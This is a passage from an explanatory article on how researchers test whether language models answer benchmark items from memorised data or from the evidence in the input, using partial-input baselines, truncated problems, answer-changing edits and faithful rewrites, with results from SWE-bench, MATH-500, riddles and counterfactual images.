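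Researchers call this a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure as choosing which part of the input to keep, cutting every training and test item down to that part, training a new model on the reduced training items, and testing it on the reduced test items. The classifier succeeded on different sentences from those it was trained on, so it was using patterns in the dataset rather than recalling particular items.

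Large language models can do something similar without the training. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) showed models a few worked examples and then only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer, and larger models tended to do better. The highest score was 58.5%, by a LLaMA model on HellaSwag, the only dataset in which people had written the correct answers and a model had written the wrong ones. The LLaMA model could therefore have used differences in style to identify the correct answers. The problem remains when language models write whole datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that labels could also be predicted from model-written hypotheses alone, and that different models seemed to produce similar clues.

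"Abduction" in the title of the 2024 paper refers to a more legitimate method, inferring the missing question from the answer options. If the options are oxygen, nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide, a well-informed reader might suppose that the question asks for the main gas in the air, and choose nitrogen. This inference produces the same correct answer as recalling the item or exploiting a flaw in the dataset would.

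Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every frontier model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model is very unlikely to have memorised the test questions, because the base model came out a year before the benchmark and the fine-tuning data did not include them. It must instead have learned which answers tend to go with which questions.

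A high score without the evidence may reflect memory, patterns across the dataset, or sensible inference from the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that success on partial input shows that a cue exists but not that models use it.

### Unfinished mathematics problems

Truncating a problem can separate recall from the other explanations better than removing a passage can, because the model has to supply the rest of the question as well as the answer. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used truncated problems to investigate why training with random rewards raised the scores of some Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but did not help Llama models.

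One of the problems begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks for how many such n 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question, about divisors, and answered 16. Many questions could begin that way, so Qwen's continuation is hard to explain as a guess.

The table shows what Qwen2.5-Math-7B did with the first 60% of the problems in several sets.

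| Problem set | Completed the problem word for word | Correct answer from 60% of the problem | Correct answer from the full problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

AIME is an annual American competition, so its 2024 and 2025 problems are similar in kind. The model could complete six of the 30 problems from 2024 (20%) but none of the 30 from 2025, although both sets are small.

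The completion rates are stronger evidence than the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of the full LiveMathBench problems, so its 2% on the truncated ones could not have been much higher whatever it had memorised. The comparison with Llama 3.1 8B has the same weakness, because that model answered only 1.6% of the full MATH-500 problems and 2.4% of the truncated ones. The instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones, so it kept about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

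The completion test works best when a large part of each problem is withheld. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B the first 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, both models completed 5% of the problems word for word, presumably because the last few words of a problem are sometimes predictable.

The prompt format also made a large difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on problems cut to 60% fell from 53.6% to 20.2% when Wu and colleagues used the model's official chat format. A tester who tried only that format would have seen much less evidence of memorisation, even though the model's weights were the same.

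### Bug reports without the code

With bug reports, a model's general knowledge is harder to separate from its memory of the item. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the reports in SWE-bench Verified, and still did so for 70% of the reports that didn't give the path away.

Some of what a model can answer without the input reflects ordinary expertise. A developer who knows scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, would look for a fault in its ridge classifier among the files for linear models. Large public projects appear all over the web, and a model can learn how one is organised without having seen a particular bug report or its fix.

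Liang and colleagues therefore tried other reports, again leaving out those that mentioned a path. o3 got 50% on mostly newer reports from the same 12 projects, and 47% on reports from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. The drop within the same projects is more informative, because knowing their layout should help with old and new reports alike. It is consistent with o3 having memorised the benchmark's own items. But the newer bugs may have been harder to locate, or the projects may have moved files since the model's training.

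The 76% is therefore not the share of SWE-bench Verified that o3 had memorised. The 20-point gap between old and new reports is a better, though still rough, indication of how much exposure to the benchmark helped.

### Details that the input could not have supplied

A model could guess a short detail such as a file name or a city. A longer or more arbitrary detail is better evidence of recall, but only if it is absent from the prompt, it matches the original item, and a competent person would not have produced it anyway. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested described car number plates in images that nobody had sent. Nothing showed that these details matched a real image, so they are evidence of invention, not memory.

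Such details sometimes appear in ordinary work. OpenAI describes a task in SWE-bench Verified whose hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly suggested that this parameter may have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework used in the task. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

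OpenAI then tested for memorised details directly. For every task in the benchmark, it used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's description, the real fix and the tests, and it could change its prompts based on the replies over 15 turns. Another model judged how much new information about the task each reply contained. OpenAI also checked the apparently strong cases for signs that GPT-5 had revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples it published.

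All three models produced details that were not in their prompts. GPT-5.2 received a task number and a fragment of a description about avoiding a database query when a username is missing. It wrote the exact condition used in the real fix, which also checks for a missing password. A good programmer might have thought of that, but the other two models' outputs are much harder to explain that way. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's identifier, reproduced the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

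These probes show that the models had memorised some of the tasks, but not how many, because OpenAI published examples without an overall rate. They also do not show how often the models use that memory when they are not pushed to recall it, although the `edit_only` case shows that this can happen. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken, which is a separate problem.

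A tester can also compare a model's whole output with the original. When Liang and colleagues cut functions out of a file, they counted how many five-token sequences in the model's replacement also appeared in the original. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects and 13.9% on tasks from other projects. Any two correct solutions will share some text, so the lower figures indicate roughly how much overlap to expect without memory of the fix.

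Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) combined two checks of this kind in *ReproBAIT*, a large-scale removal test. They asked coding agents to rebuild three published AI tools for biology without internet access, using either the abstract or the full text of each tool's paper. For ProteinMPNN, a widely copied tool that designs protein sequences, the agents' versions averaged 84.5% of the original's performance when the agents had only the abstract, and 92.2% when they had the full paper. Removing the rest of the paper lowered performance only a little, either because the agents remembered the tool or because they were good enough engineers to rebuild it without the full text.

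For the first check, a model read the agents' transcripts and looked for correct, non-obvious details that were missing from the supplied material, ignoring standard design choices as instructed. It found clear evidence of recall in 7 of 72 attempts and suggestive evidence in 17 more. Of these 24 attempts, 17 were at ProteinMPNN. The second check measured the share of an agent's code that matched the original exactly in runs of at least 25 tokens. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 6.3%, when rebuilding ProteinMPNN from the abstract. For the newest tool, no group of attempts averaged more than 0.3%.

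The two checks often disagreed about individual agents. The transcript judge flagged all three of Qwen3.8's attempts at ProteinMPNN with the full paper as suggestive of memorisation, but only 0.2% of their code matched. Code matching would miss an agent that remembered a design but wrote its own code for it. The judge can also raise false alarms. It flagged slightly more attempts when the agent had the full paper (14 of 36) than when it had the abstract (10 of 36), perhaps because it mistook details from the paper for memories. Muthupandiyan and colleagues find moderate evidence of memorisation for ProteinMPNN, but they cannot say how much it contributed to the agents' success.

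### When the model fails without the evidence

A dataset can be flawed even if a model scores low in a removal run. Feng and colleagues showed this by building datasets with a flaw that no partial-input test can find. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that the pair gave away the label but neither word did so alone. A model that sees both sentences can therefore get every item right without understanding either, though it can do no better than chance when it sees only one.

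They found a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding a single word, the last noun of the premise, raised this to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items that had previously looked hard. For example, when the extra word was "camera", it correctly marked "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. In the training data, children near cameras tended to be smiling.

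The same caution applies to benchmarks whose designers have removed the questions a model can answer without the evidence, because the model does not necessarily use the evidence to answer the rest. Asadi and colleagues took three benchmarks and dropped every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions. Much of that would have happened by luck, because if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% on the full MicroVQA benchmark to 15.4% on the questions that remained, below the 20% expected from guessing. This may be because the filter had kept only questions on which the model's first guess was wrong, and the model often stuck to that guess after seeing the image.

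A removal run can miss memorised content in a similar way, because the removed evidence may be what triggers the recall. For example, a model might not recall a fix from the bug report but might recall it on seeing the surrounding code. Liang and colleagues found signs of this when they gave models only the lines of code just before a known bug, without the bug report. In 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Opus 4 wrote at least one section of the real fix word for word. Some of those sections may be short enough to guess, but where the match does come from memory, a removal run that deletes the code also removes what triggered the recall.

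## Editing the input so that the correct answer changes

Editing the input so that the correct answer changes can show whether a model follows the evidence in its input or what it has memorised, because the two then support different answers. Removing the evidence cannot show this, because the model no longer has both sources.

### Making and checking an edit

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited well-known puzzles to make them trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because two of the counts would have to end at zero, which makes the gap between them zero. Each meeting changes the gap between any two counts by 0 or 3, so one gap would have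 to start as a multiple of 3, and the gaps here are 2, 2 and 4. Malek and colleagues changed 13 to 15, which makes the answer yes, because every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

The tester looks for the smallest edit that changes the correct answer. A small edit leaves the rest of the item unchanged, including anything that might trigger a memorised answer. If the tester rewrites the whole item and the model gets it right, the rewrite may just have removed that trigger.

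The tester then works out the new answer from the edited item alone, by hand, with a program or with an expert's help. Assuming that an edit worked is risky, because it can leave the correct answer unchanged. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, about 10% of the mathematics problems still had the same answer after one number was changed. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked each question and found that the new option was correct in only 68.

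The edited item also has to be coherent. If a tester changes Curie's birthplace to Lisbon but a later sentence calls her a native of Warsaw, a model can find support for either city. The original answer has to be wrong for the edited item. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) includes a riddle that asks which number stays the same when you add it to itself and multiply the result by 4. The only answer is zero. The edited version divides by 2 instead, so every number fits, and a model that answers "zero" from memory is still right.

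The last step is to run both versions in separate conversations, with the same question and settings, and sort the outputs for the edited item into three groups: the new answer, the original answer and anything else. Items the model got wrong before the edit should be counted separately, because it had no correct answer to keep when the input changed.

### What a return to the original answer shows

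A model can get an edited item wrong for many ordinary reasons, such as the edit making the item harder or the model making an arithmetic error. Suppose an edit changes the answer to a word problem from 42 to 57. An arithmetic error could produce 56, 47 or almost any other number. If the model answers 42, it has given the correct answer to the original problem, which it was not shown, and this is much harder to explain as an arithmetic error.

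How much a return to the original answer shows depends on how many wrong answers are plausible. On a yes/no question, every mistake is a return to the original answer, so the persistence rate equals the error rate and the tester has to compare it with chance. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) redrew famous optical illusions so that, for instance, two circles that look unequal really were unequal. Five models answered correctly only 23.74% of the time on average, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Random mistakes would not produce a score that low, so the models must have favoured the familiar answer. But one of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better on the redrawn illusions than on the originals.

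Counting questions have a similar weakness. If an edit gives a dog a fifth leg, a model that misses one leg will answer "four", which is also the original answer.

### Changed rules and altered puzzles

Early tests changed the rules of a task, which altered the answers to every item at once. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this for 11 tasks, including addition, chess and programming. In one, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 15 + 17 is 33 instead of 32. GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9 when it reasoned step by step.

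A model might fail such a test because it misinterpreted the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that also depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. In chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether an opening was legal. GPT-4 always identified the pieces' new positions correctly, but its accuracy at judging openings fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

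These results show that GPT-4's skill was partly tied to the usual rules. They do not establish that it was repeating memorised sums, because the study does not report how many of the wrong answers would have been correct in base 10. GPT-4 did much better with 16 worked examples in the prompt, reaching 88.4% accuracy in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the unfamiliar bases may be slightly harder in themselves.

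Later tests edited particular problems that models were likely to have seen. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tests whether a model recites a known solution even though a condition has changed. Its benchmark pairs 158 text problems and 57 image problems, mostly at elementary-school level and in Chinese, with versions in which a crucial condition is slightly different. Scores on the two versions differed by about 60%.

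For comparison, Malek and colleagues took 64 of their trivial puzzles that had short, checkable answers and moved each to a new setting, keeping the logic the same. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who change allegiance when they meet. A model that can solve the football version but not the chameleon version evidently has the necessary skill, and something about the familiar wording is stopping it from solving the original.

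| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| OpenAI o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All the models did better in the new setting, though for o3 the difference was only about three puzzles. The scores in the third column are still well below 100%, so the familiar wording explains only part of the failure on puzzles that were meant to be obvious. On the full set of 97 puzzles, which includes some that ask for a strategy, o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2% and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%.

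The people who wrote the trivial versions were asked to keep edits that still fooled large models, so a random set of edits would probably cause smaller drops than these.

Malek and colleagues also read the solutions and found that 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the trivial puzzles contained assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. Of those, 22 repeated the original solution almost exactly and ended in a wrong answer. Another six ended in the right answer. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes" by working through the algebra of the original proof and finding that it no longer ruled out the outcome. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off. A tester who reads only the final answer would count this as a flip, which is fair because o1 used the new number, even though its method came from the original puzzle.

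Fascendini and colleagues, whose study covers the newest models in these tests, removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the edited versions. The 100 people who took the same test did better on the edited versions, averaging 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals. Their score on the edited versions suggests that most of those riddles were clear enough.

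In 90.8% of their mistakes on the edited riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick. This could come from recall of the particular riddle or from a general prior that anything worded like a riddle has a trick. To separate these explanations, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue, as in the completion test on unfinished mathematics problems. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles nearly word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the higher its odds of solving the original (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the lower its odds of solving the edited version (0.76). A general tendency to assume a trick would not by itself produce that link with individual riddles, so this is good evidence that memory of the specific riddle caused some of the mistakes.

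The nine models varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly took most of the edited riddles literally and scored 91% across both versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. None of the models used extended reasoning, and the three leading ones now have successors, so the averages are a poor predictor of how a late-2026 model would perform with extended reasoning.

### Recall or unwritten computation

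Answer-changing edits can also help explain how a model answers before writing any reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tested three open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The models often gave the right answer even with their written reasoning cut off at the very start. Either they had worked out the answer internally or they remembered it from training.

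To find out which, the study took the problems that each model could solve without written reasoning and changed one number in each.

| Model | Original answer kept, no written reasoning (English) | Original answer kept, with written reasoning (English) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31% | 25% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% |

Across all the languages, the models kept the original answer on 27% to 52% of problems when they answered without written reasoning, and on 12% to 32% when they used it. The study concludes that the models rely partly on memorisation but mostly recompute the answer.

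The true persistence rates are probably lower than those in the table. About a tenth of the edits did not change the answer, so on those problems the "original" answer was still correct. Each model also had ten attempts at each problem, and one match was enough to count. However, the study scored the edited problems only for the original answer, so a model that dropped it and guessed wrongly would look the same as one that computed the new answer correctly. The low persistence rates are evidence against pure recall, but showing that the models recompute also requires a flip rate.

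### Passages that contradict what the model knows

In reading tests, researchers edit the passage, for example by replacing "Warsaw" with "Lisbon". In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type.

*LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automated the process to repair leaked benchmarks. Its questions come with thousands of words of context, so the system first has to find the part needed to answer them. A strong reasoning model answers a reworded version of the question and writes out its reasoning. The system then uses the question, answer and reasoning as a search query to retrieve the closest chunks of the context. If the model can answer from those chunks alone, the system treats them as the key evidence; otherwise, it searches again.

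Next, a model writes several versions of the key evidence that contradict the original, for example by changing "Dubai" to "Mars". The system chooses between them using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 40 equally likely tokens. For a question q and a rewritten passage C, the score is:

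score(C) = perplexity(q) − perplexity(q given C)

Fang and colleagues keep the rewrite with the highest score, which they interpret as the one that most strongly contradicts the model's knowledge, but the formula does not seem to measure contradiction. Suppose the question has a perplexity of 40 by itself, 15 after rewrite A and 35 after rewrite B. Rewrite A scores 25 and rewrite B scores 5, so A is kept because it makes the question more predictable. The score therefore tends to be higher for rewrites that share the question's topic and wording. This may help keep the item coherent, but measuring contradiction would require using the answer, for instance by calculating how low a probability the model assigns to the new one.

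Scores on the rewritten benchmarks mostly fell. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, GPT-4o went from 69% to 45% and DeepSeek-V3 from 71% to 42%. When Fang and colleagues instead had a model pick a random alternative answer and rewrite the evidence to match, GPT-4o scored 49% and DeepSeek-V3 50%. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the answer at all, and the more elaborate rewriting lowered scores by another four to eight points.

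These drops may have occurred because a model kept its memorised answer or because the rewriting left a contradiction elsewhere in a long context. It is impossible to tell which from the reported scores, because they do not separate original answers from other mistakes. On another dataset, MuSiQue, the exact-match score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23% to 33% after rewriting, perhaps because the new evidence was easier to find.

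In a separate test, Fang and colleagues counted original answers, but they edited the question and left the context unchanged. They had a model rewrite each question so that its answer should conflict with the original one, and they allowed the tested models to reply "I don't know". On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek-V3 13%. Fang and colleagues interpret this as reliance on memory. But a test for memory has to remove the original answer from the input, and here it was still in the context, where a model that misread the new question could have found it.

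### Counterfactual images

A tester can change the correct answer cleanly by editing an image, because they control everything in it. Vo and colleagues made pictures of three-legged birds, five-legged mammals, an Adidas logo with four stripes, flags with an extra or missing star or stripe, and chessboards with a piece missing or replaced. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored 100% on unedited images of familiar subjects. On the counterfactual images, the models' average accuracy was 17.05%, and they gave the familiar answer 75.70% of the time. Their average accuracy on the animal images was 2.12%.

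Models are often poor at counting, so Vo and colleagues tested whether this alone explained the errors. When they removed the background from the images, average accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12%. Adding the subject's name to the image, such as "Adidas" above the logo, lowered accuracy to 12.56%. The object to count stayed the same, so the background and the name were influencing the answers.

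They also examined LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model whose vision encoder turns an image into numbers for the language model to use. A simple classifier trained on those numbers could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95.26% of the time. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and almost always answered "four". The encoder's output therefore contained information about the extra leg that the model's answers did not reflect. Weak counting explains some of this, because the same model was only 65.52% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five.

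For most of these images, the familiar answer comes from a general prior. Every dog in the training data is evidence that dogs have four legs. One of Vo and colleagues' tasks produced the same kind of error without any outside knowledge. They drew new grids in which the number of shapes per cell followed a pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell and asked about that cell. The models gave the number that fit the pattern in 43.45% of their answers. The models could not have memorised these grids, so a high rate of expected answers is not by itself a sign of contamination.

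Newer models improved unevenly. GPT-5 averaged 30.72% on the counterfactual set and still gave the familiar answer 57.36% of the time overall. It scored 84.72% on chess pieces but 4.76% on animals.

### Replacing the correct option

In a multiple-choice test, a tester can change the correct answer without changing the question. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". In one example, the original correct option was "Reassurance". The clinical facts stayed the same, so a doctor who knew that the patient needed only reassurance should reject the remaining options and choose the new one.

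All six models did worse on the 68 questions that passed the clinician's check. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, although with so few questions the true drop for DeepSeek-R1 could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

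Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign of pattern matching, but this kind of edit gives weaker evidence than the others. Because the original answer is no longer among the options, a model that remembers it cannot give it, and the tester cannot calculate a persistence rate. The edited question may also be harder, because choosing "None of the other answers" requires ruling out every other option instead of recognising a good one such as "Reassurance", and medical questions often ask for the best of several defensible courses of action. A tester can recover some of the lost information by asking the model to explain its choice and checking whether the explanation mentions the missing answer.

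### When the model takes the edit for a mistake

The main objection to all these tests is that a model may detect the edit and treat it as an error, as it might with the statement that the capital of Poland is London. A puzzle that differs from a famous one by a single digit can also look like a misprint, in which case giving the original answer could be a sensible correction.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), for example, edits Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the solver works out how the population grows. The edit makes the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the population stays the same. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model generated the literal interpretation, rejected it as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

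The reasoning model had clearly processed the edit, but it could restore the familiar condition only because it had memorised the familiar puzzle. Its answer therefore still depended on something outside the input, and the objection changes only the account of how the model used its memory. This distinction matters when diagnosing the failure, because a clearer prompt may help a model that overrides the edit but may not help one that never registered it.

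The simplest way to test whether a model missed an edit or noticed it and ignored it is to tell the model to use only the input. Such instructions work very well on short factual passages. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, all five models followed the document when told to use nothing else. The instructions worked much less well on the counterfactual images. Vo and colleagues told models to answer only from what was visible and not to assume anything from prior knowledge, but average accuracy rose by just 1.87 percentage points. If the models had detected edits such as the fifth leg and ignored them, this instruction should have helped far more.

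In a test with a stronger prompt, Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, described the labels as verified, and added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the original number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. Nearly 79% of answers were neither the original number nor the right one, so the prompt steered the model away from "four" without getting it to count correctly. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, so that model could often count the legs correctly but had been giving the expected answer instead.

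A tester can also choose edits that don't introduce false statements about the world. If a word problem gives Tom seven apples instead of five, it contradicts nothing the model has learned, so there is no false claim to reject. Patched code has the same advantage in security analysis, since a corrected function is just a different program. The edited riddles go further by removing an oddity from the original. If a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, only someone who knows the original riddle would suspect a misprint. The models' failures on these riddles are therefore hard to explain as caution.

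Fictional names are another way to deal with the problem. If the passage is about an invented physicist born in Lisbon, the model has no memorised birthplace that conflicts with it. The persistence rate no longer means anything, because there is no original answer to return to, but the result can be compared with the result for a real name. If a model answers "Lisbon" for the invented physicist and "Warsaw" when the same passage names Curie, it can read the passage, and the famous name changes its answer.

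That comparison still doesn't show whether the model registered the edit to Curie's passage. A comprehension check like the one Wu and colleagues used can help. The tester asks the model to copy out the sentence that gives Curie's birthplace, then asks the usual question in a separate conversation. If the model copies "Lisbon" but answers "Warsaw", it can read the edit and probably answered from memory despite it. If it writes "Warsaw" even when copying, memorised content has replaced the edited text in its output.

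## Rewriting the input so that the correct answer stays the same

If a familiar name or phrase triggers recall, replacing it without changing the correct answer should make recall less likely. A model that works from the evidence in the input should answer as accurately as before. The edit doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, so the model also shouldn't treat it as a mistake.

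In the Curie example, a tester could call her "Dr Hale" throughout the passage and leave Warsaw unchanged. The question has to use the new name too, because the name Marie Skłodowska Curie could trigger the memory by itself. Even then, a model might recognise her from her year of birth and her move to Paris to study physics, which are still in the passage.

If c* and e* are the rewritten cue and evidence, the tester measures:

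rewriting drop = P(y | c, e) − P(y | c*, e*)

The weakness of this measure is that memory and evidence still support the same answer. A model that still recalls the answer after the rewrite will be right, so unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out recall. A large drop in accuracy doesn't prove recall either, because the rewrite may have made the item harder, or the model may read unfamiliar wording badly.

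### Checking that a rewrite is faithful

| Rewrite | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | A function gets a new name everywhere it appears | Run the program's tests |
| Paraphrase | "Her birthplace was Warsaw" replaces "She was born in Warsaw" | Have a person compare the facts in the two versions |
| Reordering | The functions in a file appear in a different order | Check that nothing comes before something it depends on, then run the tests |
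| Equivalent code | A different set of instructions produces the same results | Run the tests and have a programmer review the code |
| Anonymisation | "FIRM_1" replaces a company's name | Ask a separate model to name the company |

When the task is to repair a bug, tests that passed before the rewrite must still pass, and tests that failed because of the bug must still fail. If the failing tests start to pass, the rewrite has fixed the bug by accident and left the model nothing to repair. Tests cover only some of a program's behaviour, so human review is still useful.

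Running tests can't show whether a paraphrase has kept the original meaning. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, replaced nouns and verbs in eight language tasks with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They then used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to compare a sample of the rewritten sentences with the originals. It classified 94.67% as having the same meaning, so about one rewrite in twenty may have changed the task.

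On three of the tasks, the models lost roughly 16% to 27.5% of their original accuracy, which the faulty rewrites alone can't easily explain. The four models, from the OLMo and Pythia families, have public training data, and Ruzzetti and colleagues confirmed that the synonyms were generally rarer in it than the original words. They conclude that the models rely too heavily on familiar wording. But a drop of this size can occur even if a model hasn't memorised any of the test sentences, because models can process rare words less well than common ones.

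### A code repository with unfamiliar names

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* applies several kinds of rewrite to SWE-bench Verified. Before rewriting anything, the study measured how much the models already remembered. Experts split each bug report into pieces and revealed them to a model round by round, along with the task's identifier. The model could not see the code, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts looked in the model's response for correct details that the prompt had not yet supplied. They sorted these details into names of files or functions, the logic of the fix, and the content of the patch or tests.

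For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed evidence of leakage, and more than 18% showed leakage that reached the level of the patch or tests. The 18% figure is more reliable because the 65% appears to include tasks on which a model produced only the name of a file or function, which it can often guess. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, o3 named the right file for about half of the bug reports from outside the benchmark.

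The study then rewrote the tasks at four levels:

1. One model rewords the bug report, a second checks that no requirement has gone missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. The system renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. It splits each name into parts and replaces each part consistently, so `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" can become "Ledger" in other names too. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay the same.
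3. The system shuffles the order of functions, classes and methods within a file, but keeps each one after anything it needs when the file loads.
4. A model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different and behaves the same way.

At the second level, the agent reads and types the new names, and the system translates its commands back to the original names before running them, so the real files don't change. The third and fourth levels do change the files, and the study kept only versions that met both test conditions. Reviewers also compared 100 random tasks at each level with the originals. The models attempted three rewritten versions of every task, and the table gives the average share they solved.

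| Model | Original | Report reworded | Names changed | Order changed | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

All four levels together lowered the scores by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini had the largest drop, but the study tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

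Renaming had the largest effect of any single level, and by itself it lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four levels together. Rewording the bug report made almost no difference. Renaming may have had a larger effect partly because it covered the whole project, while the third and fourth levels changed only the files or lines involved in the real fix, to save computation. Names also carry meaning. `QuerySet` gives any programmer a rough idea of what the class does, while `LedgerSuite` sounds like accounting software, so renaming could make the code harder to follow even for a model that had never seen the project.

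The agents also took about twice as many actions on the rewritten tasks. GPT-5.4-mini went from an average of 11 actions per task to 20, and DeepSeek from 46 to 100. For both models, more than 80% of the extra actions involved moving between folders, searching, reading, or running small pieces of code to see what they did. Few involved editing or testing. In one Django task, an agent working with the original names searched for a familiar pattern, found the faulty code almost at once and finished in 37 actions. With the new names, it needed 217 actions to produce the same patch.

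The agent could have produced these results from general knowledge of Django without having memorised the fix. The drop in scores may reflect both general knowledge of a project and recall of particular fixes.

### The same rewrite on newer tasks

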